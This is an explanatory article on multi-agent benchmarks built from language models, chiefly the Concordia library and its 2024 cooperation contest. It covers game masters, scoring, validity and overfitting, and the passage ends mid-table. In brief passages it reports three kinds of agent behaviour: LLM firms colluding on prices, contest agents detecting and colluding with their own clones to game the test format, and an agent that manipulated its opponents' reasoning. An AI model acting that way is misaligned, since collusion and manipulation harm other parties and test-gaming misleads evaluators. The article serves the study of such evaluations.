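# Multi-agent simulations built from language models as evaluation benchmarks

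## What these benchmarks are made of

A multi-agent simulation benchmark tests an AI agent by placing it in a social situation with other agents, such as a sale, a strike or an alliance between two villages, and scoring how well it does. Large language models, programs that generate text by predicting how a passage continues, have made it possible to run these tests entirely in words. The agent reads a description of its situation, writes what it intends to do, and then reads what happened as a result. Language models usually play the other characters too, and they often decide the consequences of each action and award the score. Unlike an ordinary exam for a language model, a social simulation has no fixed list of questions or answer key, because what the agent reads at each point depends on its earlier actions and how the other models responded.

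Such a benchmark has four parts. The *focal agent* is the agent under test. The *co-players* are the other agents, whether they follow a script or run on a language model. The *game master* decides the results of the players' actions and tells each player what it observes. The *scorer* turns the outcome into a number. A *run* is one complete play-through, from the starting state to the score.

### One turn of a negotiation

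*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) includes a few lines from a run of this kind. The run comes from the Concordia Contest, a 2024 competition between cooperative agents, and uses a setting called Haggling, where merchants in Fruitville bargain over several rounds. An agent playing Maeve Parsnipvale has bruised apples to sell, and a character named Linnea may buy them. Maeve asks for one and a half coins per apple. Linnea evidently offers one coin, since Maeve calls that "a bit low" and proposes one and a quarter.

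Treat Maeve as the focal agent and Linnea as a co-player, and slow that last exchange down. Linnea's offer reaches Maeve's agent as an observation, a sentence or two of English. The agent replies with a stated intention, which is to propose one and a quarter. So far nothing has changed in Fruitville, because an intention is only an attempt. The game master now has to rule on it. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, introduced Concordia, the software library behind the contest, and they list four questions that its game master answers over and over:

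1. What is the state of the world?
2. Given that state, what event results from the player's attempt?
3. What do the players observe of the event?
4. What does the event do to the *grounded variables*, the quantities that the game master tracks and checks, such as money?

In Maeve's case, the event might read "Maeve offers Linnea the apples at one and a quarter coins each". Linnea receives an observation of the offer, but a merchant at the far end of the market doesn't if the game master judges that she was out of earshot. No coins move until Linnea accepts, and if she accepts with only one coin, the game master can refuse the payment.

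Vezhnevets and colleagues write the turn as three random draws:

$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(\mathbf{z}_t)), \qquad e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t), \qquad o^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^o(\mathbf{z}_{t+1}))$$

Here $p$ is the language model, $a_t$ the player's attempted action, $e_t$ the event and $o^i_{t+1}$ the next observation for player $i$. Working memory is $\mathbf{z}$, which is the player's own in the first draw and the game master's in the other two. Each function $f$ arranges this memory into a prompt. The agent under test makes only the first draw, and the benchmark makes the other two. Unless program code replaces those two draws, an agent that bargains identically in two runs can still get different results.

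In the last step of the contest, a language model assigned numbers to the outcomes that the game master had produced. This scoring needs more than the dialogue, as Maeve's apple sale shows. Earlier in the haggling, she says she paid two coins for each apple. If she did, selling them at one and a quarter loses her three quarters of a coin per apple. If the model behind her made the figure up, as a bluff or by accident, the sale may have been a good one. The quoted lines fit either reading, so judging the sale requires a record of what she actually paid. Smith and colleagues also had a language model summarise how agents behaved. Its summary of this sale credits Maeve with patience and "a pragmatic agreement" but leaves out the two coins.

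### How Concordia builds players and game masters

*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes the library's current design, which borrows from software for making video games. Every participant is an *entity*, which is little more than a name and a set of *components*, reusable modules that each handle one aspect of the entity, such as its memory, goals or plans. The game master is also an entity, so a designer builds it the same way as a character such as a merchant, but with different components.

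Components can mix Python code with calls to a language model in any proportion. A hunger component can use simple arithmetic to track how many calories a character has eaten and when. A self-reflection component sends the language model the question "What kind of person am I?" and passes on the reply. Designers have the same choice for the simulated world. A game master can use the model to make up the effect of every action, or it can restrict the model with hard-coded rules about who owns what.

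The engine, the loop that drives a simulation, makes two main calls on an entity. The first, *observe*, delivers an observation, which each component can process, for instance by storing it in memory. The second, *act*, requests an action. All the *context components* first contribute information. Maeve's might supply her stock of apples, her plan for the day and her recollection of Linnea's last offer. A single *acting component* then combines these contributions into one action, after which the context components can update themselves to reflect it. An entity takes exactly one action per step, whether the step lasts a second or a year, so it has exactly one acting component.

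This modular design lets researchers change one component at a time. If an agent keeps failing at negotiation, for example, a researcher can replace its planning component and rerun the scenario with everything else unchanged. It also means that "the agent" in a published result consists of a language model and its *scaffold*, the code that supplies memory, planning steps and prompts. Contest entrants wrote only scaffolds, and the organisers ran all of them on the same model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, so that no team could win by paying for a stronger one. The ranking therefore compares scaffolds on one small model and gives no direct evidence of how they would rank on another.

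Concordia offers three engines, which differ in when the players act. With a sequential engine, they take turns, as in Maeve's haggling. A simultaneous engine collects everyone's action for the same time step before the game master resolves them together. An asynchronous engine lets each player act at any time, independently of the others. The United Nations University (UNU) has built a form-based tool for setting up Concordia simulations, and its templates illustrate which engine suits which scenario. They run a peace negotiation sequentially, a sealed-bid art auction simultaneously, and a social media policy debate asynchronously. The choice of engine can change the game. If the auction ran sequentially and the game master announced each bid as it came in, the last bidder would know the price to beat.

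The 2024 contest ran on version 1.8.9 of the library, so its results come from an older design than the one described above. According to the library's change log, Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026), version 2.0.0 added the sequential and simultaneous engines in July 2025 and turned game masters into entities. The asynchronous engine followed in March 2026.

### Evaluating, storytelling and modelling society

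People build these simulations for different reasons, and a benchmark can go wrong if it reuses a setting chosen for another purpose. Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) sort the reasons into three, adapting a typology that the game designer Ron Edwards proposed for tabletop role-playing games. The *Evaluationist* wants to find out which AI systems perform better, and in what contexts. The *Dramatist* wants a good story. The *Simulationist* wants a model of a real social process that is faithful enough to forecast with or learn from. The labels describe a user's goal, and one library can serve all three. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that a single scenario cannot serve them equally well, because a rule that helps one purpose tends to hinder another. They base this on design experience and do not test it experimentally, but examples are easy to find.

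The order in which players act can also affect their scores. The UNU tool lets a designer fix the order, randomise it or leave it to the game master. Someone modelling a market might leave it to the game master, since real traders don't speak in a set order and pushier ones speak more. Suppose that two candidate agents play Maeve in separate runs of a market with two rival sellers. The first writes long, vivid lines, and the game master, a language model that picks the next speaker, picks it often. It makes six offers before the buyer runs out of money. The second writes tersely and makes three. The first agent's higher score then reflects both its bargaining skill and the game master's tendency to pick vivid writers, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. A fixed order gives both agents the same number of turns. A random order also stops either of them from always going first, provided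 there are enough runs for the luck to even out.

Getting a turn to speak is arguably a social skill, and a designer who wants to test it can write a rule for interruptions and score that skill separately.

Vezhnevets and colleagues list four typical features of evaluation systems. *Standardised scenarios* present the same challenge in every run, so the apples and purses are the same whoever plays Maeve. *Clear success metrics*, such as coins earned above cost, allow an unambiguous ranking. *Controlled variability* means deliberately introducing new elements to test whether an agent's skill carries over to situations its developers did not prepare it for. The contest's organisers did this by changing the time, the place and the number of players. *Cross-play* means running the agent with different partners, since a seller that does well against copies of itself may do badly against a stranger.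 Standardised scenarios and controlled variability can conflict if applied carelessly, but they are compatible when the variation is between scenarios and every candidate faces the same set.

### From Melting Pot to the Concordia Contest

Much of this vocabulary is older than language-model agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to test how agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards handle situations they had not trained in. Building a new test world is about as much work as designing a computer game, but one agent's behaviour is part of another agent's environment, so adding new co-players to an existing world makes a new test. The paper calls the world and its rules the *substrate* and the co-players the *background population*, and the two together make a *scenario*.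 Agents could train in the substrate as much as they liked but never with the background population. The agents being tested outnumber the background population in *resident* mode and are outnumbered by it in *visitor* mode. The paper compares this to the problem facing a maker of self-driving cars, who cannot know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The suite had over 80 scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and Duéñez-Guzmán, 2022) enlarged it and added scenarios in which players have unequal roles. Concordia followed in December 2023 from an overlapping group of researchers, mainly as a tool for modelling human social life. The 2024 contest combined Melting Pot's method of testing with Concordia's worlds of text. The release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025) list "substrate" and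 "scenario" as new concepts in September 2024, in the same version that added haggling over fruit.

In Melting Pot, program code determined the consequences of every action and each player's reward, so the game's rules covered the work of both the game master and the scorer. In language-based simulations, players can attempt anything they can put into words, so no programmer can list every consequence in advance. Smith and colleagues also define a substrate as a game without rewards, which means the score has to come from somewhere else. Language models took over much of the work of deciding consequences and scoring, and they can make mistakes in either.

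### Reliability and validity

Whether to trust a score from such a system depends on three properties. *Reliability* is how closely repeated measurements agree. If Maeve's agent plays the same scenario fifty times under the same settings and its scores range from terrible to excellent, any single score is nearly useless. A common measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation coefficient, which the UNU tool calculates for simulated characters' questionnaire answers across repeated runs. A value near 1 means the answers are stable from run to run, and a value near 0 means they are mostly noise.

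*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is named after. Haggling is labeled "negotiation", but its payoffs encourage agreement, so an agent that accepts every tolerable offer might earn a respectable score without negotiating. More runs would not expose the problem, because the agent would earn that score every time. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it.

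*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the simulation, for example with human traders or with purchasing agents that companies have deployed. In 2023 Vezhnevets and colleagues called finding the conditions for external validity the highest priority for research with simulated societies. They ranked evidence from real life highest, above controlled experiments, observational data and agreement with earlier theory. They were writing about models of human society, in which the simulated people must behave like real ones in whatever respect is under study. A benchmark requires less realism. Fruitville's merchants can be quite unlike real merchants, as long as the agents that do better in Fruitville also do better in the dealings that the benchmark is supposed to predict.

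## Defining the ability and writing scenarios that require it

A benchmark's designers must define an ability and write situations that require it before anyone can check whether a score reflects that ability. The organisers of the Concordia Contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, published their attempt to do both for *cooperative intelligence*.

Smith and colleagues build on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve *mutual gains*, outcomes that benefit all the players involved, in a wide range of environments and with a wide range of co-players. A merchant who sells rotten apples to a trusting buyer achieves a goal but not a mutual gain, because the buyer doesn't benefit.

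The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for entries, *Cooperative AI Contest*, had given contestants a broader definition of cooperative intelligence, as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare". The two definitions differ when a deal affects people who are not part of it. If two apple sellers in Fruitville agree to keep prices high, both gain and every buyer loses. Language models can reach such arrangements without being told to. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, model-run firms competed in a simulated market with two sellers while another model kept revising the strategic advice they shared. The firms found stable ways to collude. In a scenario whose only players are the sellers, such collusion would count as mutual gain. A designer who wants to measure the broader ability therefore has to include the buyers,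 either as players or in the score.

### Substrates and scenarios in symbols

Smith and colleagues define a substrate as a *partially observable stochastic game without rewards*. It is a game in which players act repeatedly, chance affects the results, and each player sees only part of what is going on. They write it as

$$E = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{A}, p \rangle$$

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the world. One state of Fruitville covers who holds which fruit, how many coins each merchant has and what they have said so far.
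- $\mathcal{O} = O_1 \times \dots \times O_n$ is the set of possible observations for the $n$ players. If Maeve is player 1, $O_1$ contains everything she might read.
- $\mathcal{A} = A_1 \times \dots \times A_n$ is the set of possible combinations of actions, one per player.
- $p: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{O})$ is the rule for what happens next. It takes the current state and everyone's actions, and gives a probability for each possible next state and set of observations. The symbol $\Delta$ stands for the set of all probability distributions. In Concordia, the game master does the work of $p$.

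A player's *policy*, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action after every possible history of observations and actions. An agent that crashes when a buyer changes the subject therefore does not have a policy in this sense.

A scenario adds the other players:

$$G = \langle E, \rho, m \rangle$$

Here $\rho$ is the *background strategy*, the policy that the co-players follow, and $m$ is the mode, either resident (focal agents in the majority) or visitor (in the minority). The score $s(G, \pi)$ is a single number for policy $\pi$ in scenario $G$. This notation shows which parts of a scenario a designer can vary separately. For example, a designer can put stubborn co-players in a market in one scenario and naive altruists in the same market in the next, and any difference in an agent's average score then comes from the change in co-players.

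### Deciding in advance what counts as cooperation

The contest's designers wanted scenarios to be *cooperation-eliciting*, meaning that a focal agent does well if, and only if, it takes opportunities for mutual gain. They borrowed from the economist Thomas Schelling, who simplified complicated group problems into choices between two options. Before any agent played, they divided the strategies that players could jointly follow into cooperative and non-cooperative ones. Their protocol bases the score on the proportion of players who follow jointly cooperative strategies, which avoids the old problem in economics of how to weigh one person's gain against another's.

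In the contest, each agent earned a score for its own results. The organisers reasoned that an agent had to cooperate skilfully to do well individually, and that defecting "typically" lowered its own performance too. Whether that is true depends on the payoffs and the co-players, as a hypothetical example of a strike shows.

Suppose there are five workers. Anyone who works earns 1 coin that day. If at least three strike, the boss gives way, which is worth 3 coins to every worker, including those who kept working. One worker's earnings then depend on how many of the other four strike:

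| Other workers on strike | Earnings from striking | Earnings from working |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 or 4 | 3 | 4 |

If all five workers strike, each gets 3 coins, and if nobody does, each gets 1, so a designer would reasonably label striking as the cooperative choice. But an individual worker earns more by striking only when exactly two others strike. If all four others strike, a worker who keeps working earns 4 coins, the most anyone can get. An agent scored on its own earnings would therefore get the highest score for free-riding, while an agent scored on the proportion of workers who strike would lose points for it.

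Repeating the game can remove the incentive to free-ride, depending on how the co-players behave. Suppose the strike lasts five days and the other four workers strike until someone free-rides, then work every remaining day. A free-rider earns 8 coins, 4 on the first day and 1 on each of the other four, while a loyal striker earns 15. If the other four strike every day regardless, the free-rider earns 20 and the loyal striker still earns 15. The rules are the same in both cases, so a designer cannot say that a substrate elicits cooperation without knowing who else is playing.

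An easy test is to run simple fixed agents through every scenario before the contest opens: one that always cooperates, one that never does, and one that cooperates as long as others do. If the agent that never cooperates scores highest, either the scenario's label or its payoffs need to change. Smith and colleagues do not report scores for agents like these, so the claim that their scenarios rewarded cooperation rests largely on how the scenarios were designed.

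Smith and colleagues write that they guaranteed cooperative conditions in both phases of the contest, but there are signs that these did not always hold. They also report putting uncooperative co-players into some of the final scenarios to see whether agents would adapt. Avoiding exploitation is a useful skill, but scoring well among such co-players shows caution more than cooperation. In a survey after the contest, participants complained that the ratings sometimes clashed with intuitive ideas of cooperation. One team described its entry, *peace_agent*, as an adversarial agent that manipulated its opponents' reasoning in a "zero-sum competitive environment", the opposite of what the organisers meant to build. The winning entry was closer to their intention, as it looked for common ground with the other agents while considering its own expected profit.

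A designer who writes "you are cooperative" into a co-player's prompt should also check how the co-player actually behaves. Willis, Du and Leibo, in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, asked language models to write complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the prompts called for a particular disposition, the models showed biases, and the format of the prompt affected how well the strategies did relative to one another.

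Another difficulty is that free text lets a player do something that fits neither category. For example, a worker might keep working and give the wages to the strikers. Dividing strategies into two kinds works best when conversation leads up to a fixed choice, such as whether to strike today.

### The five substrates

All the contest's scenarios came from five substrates. The last column of the table lists the tags the designers gave each one to mark the abilities they expected it to require.

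| Substrate | Situation | Where interests conflict | Ability tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants play a series of small games, discussing strategy before they commit to a choice | Each can gain at the others' expense, but they will meet again | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose which pub to go to, and a pub may be unexpectedly closed | Each has a favourite pub but wants company | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
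| Haggling | Two to four merchants bargain over fruit for several rounds | Each wants a better price, but no deal means no profit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers facing wage cuts decide each day whether to strike | A strike helps all the workers, but strikers lose their wages | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Each elder must also satisfy influential people at home | Negotiation, persuasion |

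The small games in Reality Show include the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, which call for different kinds of cooperation. In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and both suffer if neither does. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone, so the main obstacle is a lack of trust. Stag Hunt offers nothing to gain by cheating, so learning only to resist the temptation to cheat does little to prepare an agent for it.

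In Labor Collective Action, the mutual gain is among the workers. The boss, another character, pays for their higher wages, so a designer who also counted the boss's losses might label some strikes differently.

Five substrates were turned into many scenarios by changing the time, place and number of players, and these changes test different things. If a strike moves to another town and decade but the payoffs stay the same, an agent fails only if its prompts relied on details of the old story. Going from two merchants to four changes the problem, because a seller with several possible buyers can turn down a poor offer. The biggest change to the market came during the contest, when a version dated October 1, 2024 let merchants choose which item to trade as well as the price, according to release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms.

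The final scenarios used the same five substrates as the practice ones, so the contest tested whether agents could handle new versions of familiar problems with unfamiliar partners. Testing whether they could handle a new kind of problem would have required keeping an entire substrate secret until the end.

The designers fixed the tags before the contest began, so they could not adjust them to fit the results, but this does not guarantee that the tags cover the right abilities. The call for entries listed seven abilities that the contest would test: promise-keeping, negotiation, reciprocity, reputation, partner choice, compromise and sanctioning. Only negotiation is also a tag, though sanctioning corresponds to the tag "discouraging antisocial behaviour". Promise-keeping has no tag, although the elders in State Formation have to follow through on what they agree. Coordination, hidden information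 and social networks are tags for Pub Coordination alone, so a low score there could reflect a weakness in any of the three. A version of Pub Coordination in which everyone knows which pubs are open would help to separate the effect of hidden information from the other two.

Each character also started with its own life history, made up of memories, personality traits and a place in society. When contestants wrote their agents, they did not know these histories, where the final scenarios would take place or who else would be in them. The organisers called this a "veil of ignorance", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will hold in it. Because teams could not script an agent for a known role, such as a shrewd apple seller, they had to write one that could play any character.

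### Practice scenarios, held-out scenarios and results

The development phase ran from September 15 to November 15, 2024. Teams could submit an agent once a day, and the organisers' system ran it on public scenarios and returned a score. The contest drew 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent by the deadline of November 19. The organisers then tested these agents on 14 *held-out* scenarios, which contestants had not seen. One of the settings may have been added to the code after the deadline, since the release notes for November 25 list a new time and place for Reality Show alongside updated scripts for the evaluation phase. Adding scenarios after entries close is a simple way to ensure that nobody has tuned an agent to them.

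To compare scenarios with different payoffs, Smith and colleagues rescaled each score:

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in that scenario. The mean was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. Results varied widely between scenarios. In most of them agents did relatively poorly, in several the average was above half the theoretical maximum, and in one it approached 90 per cent.

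The score places earnings on a scale from the lowest possible to the highest possible, so 0.426 does not mean "43 per cent cooperative". In the one-day strike above, those limits are 0 and 4, so a worker scores 0.75 in a perfectly solid strike and 0.25 in a group that never strikes. Smith and colleagues do not explain how they calculated each maximum. If some other maximums also require exploiting other players, perfect cooperation would score less than 1 in those cases too. The maximum may also be out of reach when the co-players refuse to cooperate.

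A comparison with a known agent is easier to interpret. The organisers used a *rational agent* supplied with Concordia. UNU describes the library's current version of it as making "utility-maximizing game-theoretic decisions", which means it picks the option with the highest expected payoff. Smith and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounted for differences in scenario difficulty, and found that only five agents did clearly better than this baseline. Most did about as well or significantly worse.

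The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, an earlier results post from March 2025, reported that 15 of the 25 teams' submissions outperformed the best preset agent. Only five of these scaffolds, which the teams had worked on for two months, were clearly better. The other ten may have been ahead by margins too small to distinguish from luck, which would explain the difference between the two counts.

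The baseline agents may have changed before the final comparison. The twenty teams that answered the survey mentioned testing against baseline agents sixteen times as a way of checking ideas. The release notes for November 25, six days after the deadline, list improvements to "a few baseline agents" and an alternative version of the rational agent. If the final comparison used the improved baselines, some teams faced a stronger opponent than the one they had practised against. Freezing the baselines on the day a contest opens avoids this problem.

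### Why scores fell on the held-out scenarios

Several participants told the organisers that their agents had scored markedly higher in the development phase than in the evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that this may reflect *overfitting*, which means tuning a system so closely to the practice material that the improvements do not carry over to anything else. If so, they add, the low final scores may not show the limits of what language models can do. Overfitting is plausible, since teams received a daily score on public scenarios and watched a public leaderboard. But there are other reasons to expect a drop, and Smith and colleagues do not publish the development scores that would help to distinguish between the explanations.

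The held-out scenarios may have been harder. In the development phase all the co-players were inclined to cooperate, while some of those in the evaluation were not. The software also changed during the contest. State Formation was not released until October 19, more than a month after the start, which left teams less time to prepare for it. A bug that kept some players from seeing the results of certain steps was not fixed until November 13, two days before the development phase ended. Participants also complained that a mid-contest change to the evaluation model had disrupted their comparisons.

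Luck would also produce a drop. The 878 attempts average no more than about 35 for each of the 25 final teams. If a team submits the same agent 35 times and its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best score will, on average, be about $2.1\sigma$ above the agent's true mean. The agent's next score will therefore be lower than its best on average, even on the same scenarios. Participants described the leaderboard as volatile, and some teams stopped chasing high scores and worked on consistency instead.

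An organiser can separate these causes by running the final agents again on the public scenarios, under the same software and settings as the held-out ones. The fresh scores remove the advantage of having picked the luckiest attempt. Running an agent that nobody tuned on both sets then shows how much harder the held-out set is. If $D$ is an agent's mean on fresh runs of the public scenarios and $H$ is its mean on the held-out ones, an estimate of overfitting for agent $a$, with untuned agent $b$ as the reference, is

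$$(D_a - H_a) - (D_b - H_b)$$

If a contestant's agent drops from 0.60 to 0.45 and the untuned agent drops from 0.50 to 0.42, the harder held-out scenarios account for 0.08 of the contestant's drop, and the remaining 0.07 is probably overfitting. This assumes that the harder scenarios lower both agents' scores equally, which is more believable if several different untuned agents drop by a similar amount.

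Held-out scenarios cannot reveal overfitting to the format of the test, because the format stays the same. Contestants knew that their agents would sometimes play alongside copies of themselves, and some exploited this. *Secret AIgent* was designed to detect its clones and cooperate with them. *Sherlock* looked for potential colluders and switched strategy depending on whether it found any. Such tricks could work as well in held-out scenarios as in public ones, but they are of little use to a deployed agent that never meets its own copies.

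Smith and colleagues have published the 14 previously secret scenarios with the rest of the contest's code, which lets other researchers inspect and repeat the work. But developers can now tune new agents to these scenarios, and newer language models may have been trained on them. A high score today would therefore be weaker evidence of general ability than the same score in November 2024. A benchmark meant to last needs a supply of new scenarios, with the old ones released for practice as they are replaced.

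Mistakes are harder to catch when few people can see the scenarios. Google DeepMind's *Changelog* (2024) for Melting Pot records that two scenarios in its 2023 contest "were set up wrongly". In one, the agents met the wrong scripted co-player. A reviewer who is not competing can look for such errors without revealing the scenarios to contestants.

### Results from a 2024 model

The organisers chose Gemma 2 9B for its balance of cost and performance, but it was small even then. Smith and colleagues report that models sometimes produced no meaningful output. Participants often found that an agent's dialogue did not match its later actions. An agent that promises to strike and then goes to work may be deceitful, or its model may have lost track of the promise. With a model this weak, the second explanation is often more likely. The mean of 0.426 is therefore poor evidence of how well 2026 models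 cooperate.

No one appears to have published scores for the 14 scenarios on a 2025 or 2026 model. UNU's simulation builder includes versions of the pub, strike and village stories that run on recent models, but UNU gives no agent scores for them. The original scenarios need a version of the library from before its redesign. Google DeepMind (2026) lists all deprecated files as deleted in February 2026, but the contest version is still available under its own release tag. A useful first experiment would rerun the rational agent on a current model, along with the five scaffolds that beat it. If the gap disappeared, the scaffolds had mostly been making up for Gemma 2's weaknesses.

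Newer work has mostly built new tests, some of which define the ability differently. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts players into a conquest game where each has a secret objective and the first to achieve it wins. Players can negotiate privately, but their agreements are not binding. Cooperation here is a means of winning, so a well-timed betrayal can be good play, whereas the Concordia organisers wanted to reward mutual gain. Prompts based on how humans negotiated raised the agents' win rate from 22.2 to 32.7 per cent. That is a large gain from instructions alone, but win rate measures success at beating the other players, so it could not serve as a score for cooperative intelligence as the Concordia contest defines it.

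## Deciding what happens next: program code or a language model

A designer can write the game master's rules as program code, leave its decisions to a language model, or combine the two. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of text-based simulators, recommends code when the rules are fixed and a programmer can write them all down, and a model when results depend on broad everyday knowledge. By this test, code would handle a payment for apples, while a model would decide how an elder's speech affects an anxious village.

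Code always gives the same result for the same action, state and random seed, and anyone can read it to find out why. It also costs very little to run. But someone has to write it, and players can do only what that person anticipated. A game master run by a language model can respond to almost anything, such as a merchant who offers to mend a buyer's cart in exchange for a better price. However, its rulings may be inconsistent, and the designer has to pay for model calls throughout the run. Concordia allows any mixture of the two, though Li and colleagues describe such combinations as underexplored.

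### A world made entirely of code

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduced Alem, a survival game in which code determines every consequence. Teams of three agents explore, gather materials, make tools, trade and fight across nine levels. At each step, an agent picks one action from a fixed list and can add a message for its teammates. The program processes only the action, so agents can talk freely without the program having to interpret what they say.

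The program generates a new map and a new set of joint tasks for each run. Some tasks require agents to act on the same target at the same moment, and others require one agent to finish in time a job that another has started. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how hard it is to cooperate. Specialists always succeed at their own kind of work, while anyone else succeeds with probability $1-\alpha$, which is 70 per cent on the Easy setting and 10 per cent on Hard. Raising $\alpha$ also gives agents less time to finish each other's jobs and makes more tasks require the whole team. The same seed produces the same map at every difficulty, so an unlucky map cannot explain a lower score on Hard. A designer who asked a language model for "the same market, but with tougher bargaining" could not be sure that only the bargaining had changed.

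Program code also runs the simulated world quickly. Agents that learn by trial and error can complete a billion steps on one graphics processor in under two days, or nearly 6,000 steps a second. Code does not make the language-model agents any cheaper to run, so Tessera and colleagues gave the two commercial models 10 runs per difficulty level instead of 20.

Tessera and colleagues tested 13 language models, which averaged about 6 per cent of the maximum reward at each of the three difficulty levels. On Hard, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8 per cent of the available reward for ordinary tasks but only 4.2 per cent for coordination. When they blocked messages, Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3 per cent, while its score on ordinary tasks fell only from 13.8 to 11.6. Because code determines both the results and the rewards, a game master's misjudgement cannot explain any of these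 differences.

Program code limits what agents can do. An agent in Alem cannot build a bridge unless a programmer has written bridges into the game. Agents haggling over fruit need more freedom than that, but program code can still do the arithmetic.

### Haggling with a coded ledger

Suppose Maeve has six apples, which cost her 1 coin each, and no money. Linnea has 5 coins and can resell apples for 2 coins each. In this version of the market, code holds the stock, the purses, the open offers and the payoffs, and a language model only turns speech into entries on a form. A sale then works as follows:

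1. Maeve says, "One and a quarter each, if you take four." The model fills in the form: an offer to Linnea of four apples at 1.25 coins each.
2. The code checks that Maeve has four apples and records the offer.
3. Linnea replies, "Done, and I'll put in a word for you with the baker." The model marks this as an acceptance. The form has no box for favours, so the promise changes nothing in the ledger, but Maeve still hears it.
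4. The code works out the total, checks that Linnea has 5 coins, and moves the coins and apples.

The payoffs follow from the ledger. If $q$ is the number of apples sold, $p$ the price, $c$ the seller's cost and $v$ the resale value, then

$$u_{\text{seller}} = q(p - c), \qquad u_{\text{buyer}} = q(v - p), \qquad u_{\text{seller}} + u_{\text{buyer}} = q(v - c)$$

Maeve gains 1 coin and Linnea gains 3. The price cancels out when their gains are added, so the code can report their total gain separately from how they split it.

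The model can still misread what a speaker means. "I could maybe see my way to one and a quarter" might be an offer, or Maeve might be thinking aloud. The following remedies reduce this ambiguity, but each also takes away some of the agents' freedom. One is to show the speaker the completed form and ask for confirmation before the code acts. Another is to have each agent fill in the form itself alongside its speech, much as agents do in Alem. *Doing Things with Words* (2025), a Concordia study of how language models reason about other people's beliefs, goes further by having players choose every action from a multiple-choice list.

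Now suppose the model also keeps the ledger. It correctly narrates the sale, in which Linnea pays five coins for four apples, but doesn't subtract the apples from Maeve's stock.

| | Maeve's coins | Maeve's apples | Linnea's coins | Linnea's apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Correct ledger after the sale | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Ledger with the forgotten step | 5 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

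A third merchant then buys six apples at the same price. Maeve has now sold ten apples, though she had only six, and her profit is 2.5 coins when the most she could have made at that price was 1.5. Her agent did nothing wrong, and each sale looks fine in the transcript. An agent that bargained identically under a game master with a better memory would rank below hers.

In 2023 Vezhnevets and colleagues called keeping track of such quantities the game master's most important responsibility. One way to reduce the game master's work is to give this job to a second model. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025) describes a game master made up of two agents, a Narrator and an Archivist, which can call software tools. Both agents are language models, so the arithmetic is reliable only if one of the tools does it.

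A sensible rule is to have code decide everything that enters the score wherever possible. Some results are hard to code, such as whether an elder's speech persuades the village. A designer can often replace such a judgement with a count, for instance by making the influential villagers co-players who vote on the alliance. Language models still cast the votes, but code can count them, so the game master no longer has to guess whether the speech worked.

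### How accurately models keep track of changes

*ENVSIMBENCH* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language models make errors like the forgotten apples. It defines *environment simulation ability* as a model's ability to predict the new state and the feedback that an action produces, given the current state and the code that implements the action. The 400 test cases come from 167 small software systems, such as one that verifies log-ins, and the correct answers come from running the real code. The model must write the feedback an agent would read and list every change to the stored data.

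They score the two parts separately:

$$\mathrm{FM} = \mathbf{1}[\hat{o} = o], \qquad \mathrm{CM} = \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{Apply}(s, \hat{\Delta}) = s']$$

*Feedback match* (FM) is 1 if the predicted feedback $\hat{o}$ is identical to the real feedback $o$, and 0 otherwise. *Config match* (CM) is 1 if applying the model's list of changes, $\hat{\Delta}$, to the old state $s$ gives exactly the real new state $s'$. Seven leading models from early 2026 produced these results:

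| Values that the action changes | New states predicted correctly (lowest to highest model) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 0–8% |
| 7–12 | 4–28% |

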